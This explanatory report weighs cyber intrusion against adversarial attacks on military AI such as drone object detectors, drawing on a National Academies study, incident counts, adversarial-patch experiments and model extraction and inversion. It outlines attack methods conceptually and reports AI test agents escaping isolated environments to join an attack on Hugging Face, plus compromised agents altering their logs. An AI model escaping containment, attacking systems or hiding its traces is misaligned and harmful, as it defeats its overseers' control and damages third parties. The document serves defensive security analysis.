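# Cyber intrusion as the main route to the AI in deployed defence systems, and how to defend supply chains and interfaces

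## What is inside an AI-enabled system, and where can an attacker enter?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone video, translate documents, forecast the weather and plan routes. Most of these tools are built around a trained model, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples until the model gives useful answers. The model runs on a computer with an operating system and usually a network connection, and it depends on the companies that wrote the surrounding software and the people who log in to maintain it. An attacker who compromises any of these may be able to steal, alter or switch off the model without knowing anything about machine learning. Defending any military AI therefore includes cybersecurity, the protection of computers and networks against unauthorised use.

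The *AI component* is the trained model together with its data, the code that runs it and its output. An *AI-enabled system* is the whole product that contains such a component, such as a drone or a targeting network. The *infrastructure layer* hosts the model and consists of servers, operating systems, networks and containers (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run). In its guide to cybersecurity risk in AI systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) likens this layer to a security wrapper because it supplies the model with computing power and also has to detect attacks and recover from them.

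### The 2023 study for the US Air Force

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, takes a position on how much break-ins matter to military AI. The National Academies are private institutions that advise the federal government. The Air Force's 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command requested the report, and the Department of the Air Force paid for it. The committee examined whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems rigorously, under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The National Academies asked the committee to compare the Air Force's testing methods with those of commercial industry, consider examples of "AI corruption" in operations and under cyberattack, and recommend research that might help to detect and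 limit it.

May Casterline of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the committee. Its other members came from universities, a national laboratory and firms such as Intel and Raytheon. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The committee worked from April 2022 into early 2023. Blatt (2023) announced the result that September in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*.

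*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, the fifth chapter of a 2023 National Academies report, predicts that the use of cybersecurity vulnerabilities to reach AI components will "continue to be a ...". The chapter also describes several other routes of attack. At the time, the National Academies knew of no major Air Force acquisition programme that had taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations, though classified programmes may have done so. The prediction is a forecast by specialists and needs to be tested against what has happened since.

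### A surveillance drone, part by part

On a notional surveillance drone, a camera films the ground. An onboard object detector (a model that locates and labels things in images) draws a box around a shape and labels it "missile launcher". A radio link carries the box, the coordinates and the picture to a targeting network, where an operator decides what to do.

Parts of this story are based on Project Maven, which DoD set up in April 2017 to process drone video with AI. According to the National Academies, commercial vendors sold the detection algorithms, training on DoD data adapted them for military use, and the Maven team tested each one on footage the vendors had never seen.

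The detector is built from *training data*, which consists of many frames of aerial video on which people have drawn and labelled boxes. A training program adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, until its boxes match the human ones, then saves the parameters in a *model file*. Developers rarely write the code for this from scratch and instead use *libraries*, ready-made packages of code. Many libraries are open source, which means that anyone can read them and outsiders can offer changes. A buyer can ask for a list of these packages, called a software bill of materials. A *build pipeline*, the automated steps that turn source code into a released software package, then combines the libraries and the model file into the software that goes onto the drone.

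In flight, the *inference software* loads the model file and runs it on each frame that arrives through the *sensor feed*. The *data link* carries the results to the ground, where the *operator display* shows them. Between flights, a technician connects a laptop to the *maintenance port*, reads the logs and loads new software, which may include a new version of the model. Footage from the missions can go back to the developers for retraining, which repeats the early stages.

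For a drone like this one, the suppliers and the people with access to each part might be as follows.

| Part | Who supplies it | Who can touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Earlier military flights, public datasets, a labelling contractor | Data engineers, labellers, contributors to the public datasets |
| Model file | The AI vendor, perhaps starting from a model that another organisation published | The vendor's developers, military testers, administrators of the server that stores it |
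| Libraries | Open-source projects and software firms | Their maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account |
| Build pipeline | The vendor or main contractor, perhaps on rented cloud servers | Developers, pipeline administrators, the cloud company |
| Inference software | The AI vendor, the drone maker, the chipmaker | Developers, and anyone with administrator rights on the drone's computer |
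| Sensor feed | The camera maker | Technicians, other software on the drone, and anyone who can change what the camera sees |
| Data link | The radio maker and the network operator | Network staff, and anyone near enough to jam or imitate the signal |
| Operator display | The targeting network's contractor | Operators and network administrators |
| Maintenance port | The drone maker | Maintenance crews, contractors' field staff, and whoever captures a drone |

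Everyone and everything in the middle column belongs to the drone's *supply chain*. The last four rows are *interfaces*, points where a system exchanges data or commands with people, sensors or other software. Most of the people in the table have no specialist knowledge of AI, and several work for companies that have no contract with the air force.

The people who work on the components in the table also change, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. In 2019 and 2020, Maven's testers found that a new version of a fielded vision model performed worse than the previous one, although every earlier update had been an improvement. Operators needed the update immediately, but the team held it back and eventually traced the problem to the vendor, which had lost several key data scientists within a few months. Their replacements knew the model less well and had tested the update too little. No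 attacker was involved, but new people were changing a fielded military model without the buyer's knowledge, and the buyer found out only after a test on withheld data showed the drop in performance.

### Ways in

An outsider who wants to reach the detector has to gain the kind of access that someone in the right-hand column already has. One way is through a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a programming error in a video library that lets a malformed file run the attacker's commands. Publicly catalogued flaws get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *vulnerability* to include weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code, so a maintenance laptop that nobody locks away would count.

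A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. NIST's *credential* entry defines it as an object or data structure that binds an identity to something its holder possesses and controls. The computer treats anyone who presents a technician's key as the technician, and it has no direct way to detect that the key was stolen. An attacker can also break into a supplier first and reach the system through the supplier's own deliveries.

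*Intrusion* is unauthorised access by any of these means. NIST's definition also includes failed attempts, but what happens to a model depends on the access an intruder gains.

A system's *attack surface*, as defined in the NIST entry whose wording the committee adopted, is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. This includes cameras, because an attacker can affect the system by placing a decoy in front of one, even though nobody can log in through the lens.

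The committee started with the ordinary cyber attack surface, reasoning that an AI component is data-driven software and shares most of the weaknesses of other software. It then added three features specific to AI: dependence on data in training and in operation, the model's own supply chain, and the possibility of retraining in surroundings that an adversary controls. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, catalogues *adversarial attacks*, which exploit how a model learns or computes. It leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, but the drone's defenders need to account for both kinds of attack.

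### What an attacker can do to the detector

Security engineers classify harms by which property of the information they damage. One such property is *confidentiality*, which means that only authorised people can see the information. If an intruder copies the model file from the vendor's server, the drone's detector still works as well as before, but the opponent can now test camouflage against the copy until it no longer detects a launcher. The committee warned that exposing the training and test data, even without altering them, would help an adversary in much the same way.

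*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the information without authority. An intruder in the build pipeline could violate it by replacing the model file with one that labels launchers as lorries. *Availability* means timely and reliable access to the information. An intruder could disrupt it by stopping the inference software, so that the video reaches the operator without boxes. Delays also matter, because a box that arrives two minutes late may mark a place the vehicle has already left. DoD notes that confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns for AI systems, but says the exact ranking depends on each system's mission.

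These failures differ in how easily the crew would notice them. An operator quickly sees that the boxes have disappeared, but a wrong label looks just like a right one, and the theft of a model changes nothing on the display.

"AI corruption", the term in the committee's second task, spans all of these. The committee found no standard definition and wrote its own, paraphrased here. AI corruption is any manipulation of an AI-enabled system's data, hardware or software, deliberate or accidental, that makes the system give missing, wrong or misleading results, denies or degrades its use, or makes it reveal hidden information from the AI component's training or configuration. This covers both fog on the lens and a break-in at the server. Such a broad definition suits testers, who care whether the detector still works. It is less useful for finding out how often intruders are to blame, because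 weather, paint or an altered file can each cause a missed launcher, and the display looks the same in each case.

### How much access the attacker has

Attacks on a model differ greatly in what the attacker must already hold, and it helps to separate three degrees of access.

With **full access to the model**, which researchers call the white-box setting, the attacker has the parameters and perhaps the training data. For an image *x* and a model *f*, he looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the wrong answer he wants. The parameters make the search efficient because he can use them to calculate how making any given pixel slightly lighter or darker would change the score for "launcher", and then use the results to find a pattern that a person might not see. Full access can also include permission to change the model file or its source code, which lets an intruder alter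 the model's answers without altering any images.

An attacker with **access to queries only** can submit inputs and see the answers. He might hold a stolen account on a service that analyses uploaded pictures, or a captured drone whose storage he cannot decrypt but whose detector still runs. If the answers include confidence scores, he can estimate the slopes by making small changes to an input and watching the score. If they include only labels, he has to trace the boundary where one label changes to another by trial and error. NIST lists other attacks that use queries to recover information about the training data or the model, or to increase the model's energy use or response time.

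The third attacker **controls only the scene**. He can paint vehicles, hang nets and build decoys, but he learns little about how well they work. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier misread real signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Object detectors are harder to fool, because the disguise has to work in many candidate boxes of different sizes and at different distances, angles and light levels. This attacker can also affect the model's training if footage of his decoys goes back to the developers and they include it in the next round.

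The boundaries between the three are not firm. An attacker without access to the drone's detector can develop a disguise on a similar model he has, and the disguise sometimes transfers to the detector. An intrusion can increase his access more directly. With an administrator's stolen credential, an attacker who could previously only paint vehicles may be able to copy the model file. The committee judged that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their traditional protections in place, so the risk from those attacks depends largely on whether the protections hold.

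## Why do ordinary software flaws remain the main way to reach the AI?

In its 2023 chapter, the National Academies committee thought that the most likely risks to an AI-enabled system come from cyber access to its data, model, software or output. It reasoned from what an attacker needs and gave no count of incidents.

### The committee's argument

An AI component shares many weaknesses with other software. Insiders, unpatched flaws, badly separated networks and compromised suppliers threaten a system before anyone adds a model, and adding one removes none of these threats. The committee wrote that they "frequently dominate" the threats that arrive with AI. On the surveillance drone, a flaw in the video library remains just as useful to an intruder after the air force installs the detector, and the intruder can now tamper with the detector too.

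The strongest adversarial attacks need unimpeded access to the model, which a defended system prevents. The committee found that existing research considers these attacks, and that the traditional protections of deployed Air Force systems are likely to make them impractical (Finding 5-1).

An intruder who gets past those protections has simpler options. With write access to the right servers, he can swap the model file, relabel training images or change the boxes before they reach the operator's display.

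Finding 5-1 is in some tension with the point about intruders, because the first assumes that the protections hold and the second that they fail. Both can be true if the protections stop most attackers but occasionally fail, and if an attacker who gets full access rarely needs the difficult attack. The last condition is debatable, because an integrity check may catch a replaced model file, whereas camouflage designed with a stolen copy leaves the original file untouched. The committee allowed for attacks that combine intrusion with adversarial methods when it asked for research in which a red team (specialists who play the enemy) tries to break through the cyber defences and then uses various adversarial attacks.

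Finding 5-1 also describes the research too broadly. Researchers have studied attacks that need only queries. The National Academies chapter itself discusses model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's responses and can work with limited access. It also mentions manipulating the scene and transferring attacks from one model to another, neither of which requires a break-in. The committee accordingly called cyber vulnerabilities "a primary attack vector", which allows for others.

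Finding 5-2 concerns the alternative to keeping attackers out, which is to make the model harder to fool. The committee found that researchers test attacks mostly on benchmark datasets, standard collections of examples that are inadequate for simulating attacks in operation. Making a model more robust often reduces its ordinary performance, and nobody understands this trade-off well even on the benchmarks. Defences built against known attacks do not work against novel ones. Denying access looks better because it blocks any attack that needs the access, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But the finding also slightly weakens the committee's own case, because benchmark studies that cannot simulate operational attacks cannot show that those attacks would fail in operation.

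### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows what the ranking depends on. For a single attempt,

chance of success = chance of access × chance of effect given access.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking in deeply enough to change the model or its output, and once inside gets the wrong label he wants 80% of the time. A second attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. On a closed military network, he has a 2% chance of getting that access, perhaps through a captured drone, and then succeeds 30% of the time. The table also shows the second attacker's chances against a public service.

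| Attack | Chance of access | Chance of effect given access | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Queries, closed military network | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Queries, public service | 100% | 30% | 30% |

On the closed network, the intrusion is almost seven times as likely to succeed as the query attack. Even if the query attack worked whenever the attacker had query access, it would succeed in only 2% of attempts, half the rate for the intrusion. On the public service, the query attack is more likely to succeed because anyone can send inputs. With these figures, the two attacks are equally likely to succeed when the chance of query access is about 13% (4% divided by 30%).

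So the committee's ranking depends mainly on how hard it is for an outsider to give the model inputs and see its outputs. It is reasonable to assume this is hard for a detector on a defended network, but much less so for a language model that reads email or web pages, since every message from a stranger is an input.

The calculation leaves out repeated attempts and cost. Seven independent attempts, each with a 0.6% chance of success, would give about a 4% chance of at least one success, but attempts are seldom independent because an attacker who has no way in one day usually has none the next. The two attacks are also less separate than the calculation assumes. An attacker who steals an account to send queries has already committed an intrusion, and on a closed network he may have no other way to query the model.

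### What attackers were doing by 2022

People who defend commercial systems had noticed a similar gap between research and practice. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, some attendees from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) set out to check this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many published attacks depend on gradients, which are the slopes that an attacker with full access calculates from a model's parameters.

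Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example (an input crafted to make a model err). A security company then gave them data from its deep-learning detector for phishing websites, fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades and no evidence that the attackers had computed gradients.

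They also described Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The spammer gets no immediate answer and may not know that a model was involved. In the calculation's terms, Facebook has lowered the chance that an attacker gets useful query access, even though anyone can join the service.

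The third case was a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A query count is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attacker's time.

Researchers rarely took such costs into account. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in money. They also found that researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In one paper the black-box attacker has no data resembling the target's, while in another he has ready-made models for the same task. This inconsistency makes it harder to tell which published attacks Finding 5-1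 rules out.

This only partly supports the committee. It is good evidence that criminals avoid elaborate mathematics when a simple trick will work, but weaker evidence about intrusion, because the phishers did not break into any system. They got past the detector by showing it pages that were hard for it to classify. Criminals choose the cheapest way to make money, whereas a state preparing for war can afford to spend far more on one target. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledged that real attackers may use gradients, although they could not yet prove it.

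Later work has qualified the finding more than added to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could replace gradients with fuzzing, which means trying random variations and keeping the best, so a lack of gradients does not rule out adversarial attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical case for models that detect network intrusions, arguing that real attackers lack white-box access to these models, which are not designed for outsiders to query. For the lack of real cases, it cites Apruzzese and others and does not conduct a new search of incidents.

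### How attackers reached AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) made the most careful recent count of security incidents involving agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, verified 244 against more detailed sources and kept 199 for analysis. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products. The rest came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports.

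Of the 89 demonstrations, 76 were *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in a language model's input and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. Only two of the 72 cases of real harm were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. In those 62, an agent typically did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test program that shared a database with the live site. These labels are not exact. A second AI model labelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, and in 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker.

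These figures provide little evidence about intrusion, however, because Wang and colleagues included an incident only if an action the agent chose caused the harm, and they excluded incidents caused by the vendor's own infrastructure. The theft of a model file from a server, for example, would not be among the 199 incidents.

One case in their catalogue does involve a break-in, but AI agents carried it out with no attacker directing them. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on large numbers of agents in supposedly isolated environments. Some of them got out through vulnerabilities in OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials and had moved through several of its computer clusters over a weekend.

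Databases of software flaws give much larger numbers, but they measure something different. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson, compared an expert ranking of risks to language-model software with 6,639 public records. The roughly 29 practitioners who made the ranking put prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the records, with a 90% interval from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers already defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public.

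Another explanation is that 6,297 of the records, or 95%, come from vulnerability databases. An entry means somebody found a flaw in a product, whether or not an attacker ever used it. Such databases are poorly suited to recording problems other than faults that a vendor can patch. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate the frequency of data poisoning (altering training data so that the model misbehaves) from their records and left its position to the experts' vote.

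*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examines the security issues that developers report in AI projects. It classifies 945 issues as ordinary system and software security problems, including 229 about unsafe code execution and 182 about deployment and infrastructure. The largest group, with 325 issues, concerns compatibility between programs, which mostly inconveniences developers rather than giving attackers a way in. The study confirms that AI projects have the usual software problems, but its data cannot show how often attackers exploit them.

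MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies and 66 techniques in September 2025 and introduced three grades of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades help defenders set priorities, but they do not measure how often a technique is used, since a single real use is enough for the top grade.

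The catalogue has grown quickly since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported more than 20 new case studies from a project with 16 companies, including banks, security firms and a hospital operator. Much of the catalogue's content depends on what such companies see and are willing to share. Some of the newer entries also make it harder to distinguish attacks on software from attacks on AI. For example, a technique added in September 2025 applies credential theft, a long-established attack, to a new target, the configuration of an AI agent.

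Such credentials are plentiful. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million passwords, keys and tokens newly leaked in 2025 on public pages of GitHub, where developers share code. Leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81%. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, and 2,117 of them (about 9%) were valid.

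Attackers also routinely search for exposed AI services. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) cites the firm Pillar Security, which set up decoys that resembled unprotected language-model servers and recorded about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days, or roughly 39,000 in all. Because these were attempts on decoys, they don't show how often attacks on a defended system succeed.

Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says attackers got in through exploited vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches. Talos (2026) ranks valid accounts as the second most common way in among the incidents that Cisco's security group handled in early 2026. One of those incidents began when someone accidentally published a GitHub access token on a public website, where it stayed for months. This evidence covers break-ins of every kind, so it bears on military AI only if the first step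 of the committee's argument is right and a model on an ordinary server is compromised when the server is.

Specialists mostly share the committee's view. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry and concluded that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model. But the references they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, and include one by Apruzzese and others, so their conclusion is less independent of the earlier evidence than it looks.

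### What the records miss

These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Intruders tend to leave traces in logs. When they compromise a supplier's software, as with LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, investigators can compare the altered release with the original. An attack on a model may leave no such evidence. If the drone's detector misidentifies a launcher as a lorry, the crew may attribute the error to poor light, and an air force that does discover the cause has good reasons to keep it secret.

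The effect on the statistics could be large. If victims detected and published half of all intrusions but only one in twenty attacks on models (again, invented figures), a record with ten intrusions for every attack on a model would mean that the two were equally common. The real gap is smaller. Ten of the 72 harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues studied involved an attacker, and two of the ten were prompt injection. If victims were only a quarter as likely to report prompt injection as the other attacks, it would be as common as all the others combined.

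Proving that a model was attacked is also difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues used the legal term *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof, for showing that nobody uses gradients, and they asked for research on recognising adversarial examples after the fact. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the text that misled an agent may exist only while the agent is running, and that a compromised agent may alter its own logs. The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker builds up a compromise gradually.

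Some of the bias, though, makes intrusions look rarer relative to attacks on the model itself. An intruder may steal a model without anyone noticing. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm rather than compromise, so under that rule a provider need not report an intrusion that causes no such harm. Companies may also keep quiet to protect their intellectual property. Researchers, meanwhile, publish many prompt injections because they can demonstrate them on products that anyone can buy. It is hard to say which of these distortions is the largest, and none of the studies measures them.

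Incident counts therefore can neither support nor refute the committee's claim. The claim rests on the argument about access, which is strongest for a model that takes inputs only from protected sensors and networks. To obtain such a model's parameters, or even to send it queries, an attacker usually has to break in or capture equipment first, and preventing that first step helps the defender whatever the attacker planned to do next. The argument applies much less to a military assistant that summarises documents from outside, because an outsider's text can reach the model without a break-in.

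## Which attacks on AI need no break-in?

An enemy can mislead a surveillance drone's AI without a break-in by changing what the drone films. The enemy can hide a missile launcher under a net or put a plywood decoy in the next field, and strong passwords and patched software do not prevent either. This is the best argument against treating intrusion as the main route to the AI. The argument is stronger in war than in the commercial settings that supply most incident records, because the enemy usually owns the objects a military detector looks for.

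In the previous section's invented figures, 4% of intrusion attempts succeeded, mainly because attackers rarely gained access. An enemy in view of the camera always has access, so his disguise needs to work only 4% of the time to match that rate. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how often such attacks work against real equipment.

The National Academies committee conceded that an adversary can attack an Air Force AI system through camouflage, concealment or deception even when strong cyber defences are in place, and can use the same means to corrupt data for later training. It also asked for red-team research on an adversary who never gets past the cyber defences.

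### Changing the scene

Ordinary camouflage breaks up a vehicle's outline or blends it into the background. A decoy gives the detector something false to find, and every false alarm costs an analyst time. An enemy can use both without knowing that the drone carries AI. A printed adversarial patch takes more work. The attacker starts with a detector he can run himself and searches for the pattern *p* that minimises

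average over views *v* of score("vehicle" | pattern *p*, view *v*).

The attacker cannot choose the drone's height, its angle or the light, so a pattern that works in one picture is not enough, and he averages over many pictures instead.

The best-known example is still the road-sign stickers that Eykholt and others tested in 2017. This kind of attack is harder against a camera in the air. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated a two-metre roof decal in colours that a particular printer can reproduce. The decal targeted a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, and the attacker knew the model's parameters. They tested the decal on three vehicles not used to design it. The table gives the results from almost directly overhead, with decal widths calculated from the simulated camera's focal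 length.

| Height | Width of decal in the image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 4% |

As the drone climbs, each pixel averages over a larger piece of the pattern and the fine detail disappears. Success also depended on the angle. Across all heights, it fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made less difference, with 17% success in the morning and 11% in the evening. The simulated weather was always clear.

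The decals barely affected object detectors, the kind of model on the drone. Across the four detectors that Shrestha and colleagues tested, the decals raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over an ordinary decal of the same size. They also printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to 21–49 metres. The decal did not work in any of the 21 pairs of photographs. After *n* independent trials with no success, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 13% for 21 trials, so the test could have missed an attack that works one time in ten. The researchers warn that this limit does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

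Tests on full-size vehicles have produced conflicting results. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the research organisation RAND, concluded that many attacks meant to hide objects are impractical. The researchers put printed patches on a Jeep in high desert and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patches had cut detection to nearly zero in digital trials, but in the desert they stopped working above roughly 100 feet, even though the researchers had designed them with full knowledge of the detectors.

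*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites more worrying outdoor figures from a 2022 experiment by Du and others. Roof patches reduced a known detector's average confidence score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level from about 40 metres, and to between 21% and 75% from about 60 metres, depending on the car and the light. A lower score does not always hide the car. If the normal score were 0.95 and the detector reported anything above 0.5, a fall to 34% of normal would hide the car, but a fall to 75% would not. Differences in cameras, patch sizes and detectors may explain the rest of the disagreement with the Jeep test, but nobody has run the two set-ups side by side.

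Covering the whole vehicle seems to work better than a single patch. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of AI models, using a 1:18-scale model car wrapped in printed film and tested over varied angles, distances and conditions. However, a small model car near a camera is very different from a lorry seen from a drone. Many tests of patches worn by people have the same limitation. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, the patches worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres.

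Less evidence covers bad weather, and most of it comes from simulations. When Woo and Lee added digital rain, snow, fog and lighting changes to their test images, their best patch cut the detector's confidence by 78%, compared with 86% without these effects. But the simulated weather alone lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 34%, so an enemy may gain more by waiting for bad weather than by printing a patch.

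Radar works through cloud, but an enemy can change a radar scene too. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots, on vehicles in radar images. The reflectors cut a detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%. After the researchers retrained the detector on such images, it scored 56% with the reflectors present. They judged the method poor because bright spots also draw attention.

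The RAND report supports the sceptics on printed patches, on the grounds that cheaper and more effective ways of hiding often exist. Those methods need no break-in either, so the report gives little support to the claim that intrusion is the main route. It left decoys for later work.

### Building the attack on another model

An attacker who has no copy of the drone's detector can train or download another model that does the same task. A disguise that works against that model often works against the drone's detector too, because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features.

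*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for a military communications conference, tested this with patterns that resemble splinter camouflage. The researchers fixed the colours and had a program move only the shapes, guided by one version of the widely used YOLO detector. They then dressed computer-generated people in the patterns. That version's average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how completely and accurately it finds objects, fell from 0.70 with a random pattern to 0.26 with the most effective one. Across several other YOLO versions and all five colour schemes, average precision fell by about 0.37 on average, though for the most resistant version it fell by only 0.18.

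All the targets belonged to one family of detectors, so the test is weak evidence about unrelated designs. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a similar result for vehicles, where detection precision fell by at least 47% on models the attacker had not used. The Fraunhofer patterns stopped working when their whole colour scheme was replaced. This suggests that mud or faded dye could weaken them, but the researchers ran no physical tests.

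Attacks built on one model have transferred to finished products much less often than to other bare models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published sticker attacks on four recent cars from leading brands. They built each attack on two public models and tested every combination of car, sign, attack and model three times, in bright sun at 5 miles per hour. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two, both on the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

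Memory may be part of the reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, so an attacker has to hide the sign throughout the car's approach. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. In a military tracker, the same design would make a camouflaged vehicle harder to hide, since one good frame is enough to find it, but would also keep a decoy in memory for longer after one convincing glimpse.

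Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That figure is consistent with 30 frames a second and errors scattered at random. In practice, neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

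### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker can also copy a model by querying it repeatedly, which researchers call *model extraction*. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. An attacker who sees exact scores needs 1,001 queries to recover it completely. He sends all zeros to learn the constant, then sets one measurement at a time to 1 to learn each weight. A drone's detector has far more parameters and a more complex structure, so he would instead collect many pictures, record the detector's answers and train his own model to imitate them. The copy would be imperfect, but it might be good enough to use for designing camouflage against the detector.

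In model inversion, the attacker starts with a blank image and keeps any change that raises the model's score for "launcher", until the image shows what the model has learned to associate with the word. A crude search that tests each pixel of a 64 × 64 greyscale image separately takes 4,097 queries per round of changes. At ten queries a minute, 100 rounds would take about 410,000 queries and 28 days of continuous use. Better search methods need far fewer queries, but limiting the query rate and logging unusual use still make the attack harder.

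The National Academies chapter gives no measurements for inversion. It suggests protecting models with differential privacy, which adds random noise in training so that no single example has much influence on the model, but it relies largely on cyber defences that stop outsiders from sending queries. Extraction and inversion therefore count against the committee's ranking mainly where outsiders can use the model.

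### What robustness costs

Defenders cannot deny an enemy access to the scene, so they have to make the model or the system around it harder to deceive. Under Recommendation 5-1 of the National Academies report, the Air Force would fund research to measure how much this reduces ordinary performance, under operational conditions and with both known and novel attacks. The research would also look for ways to keep a fielded system working during an attack, including direct human intervention.

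Some defences harm a model's ordinary performance much more than others. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image in a way the attacker could not easily copy, which made attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested programs that find and remove patches on 540 photographs of a printed patch. Two of them removed it effectively. A third, which had done well in digital tests, often mistook people for patches, an error that would hide soldiers on a battlefield even without an attack.

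The committee warned that too much training on examples of attacks may make inversion easier and show an adversary which attacks the defenders had prepared for.

### Stealing first and deceiving later

If an intruder steals the model or its test images, his side can use them to test camouflage. The theft may happen on a supplier's server months before the deception.

Zhang and colleagues used a small set of everyday images to measure how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Their classifier was right 73% of the time before they attacked it by altering pixels.

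| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |

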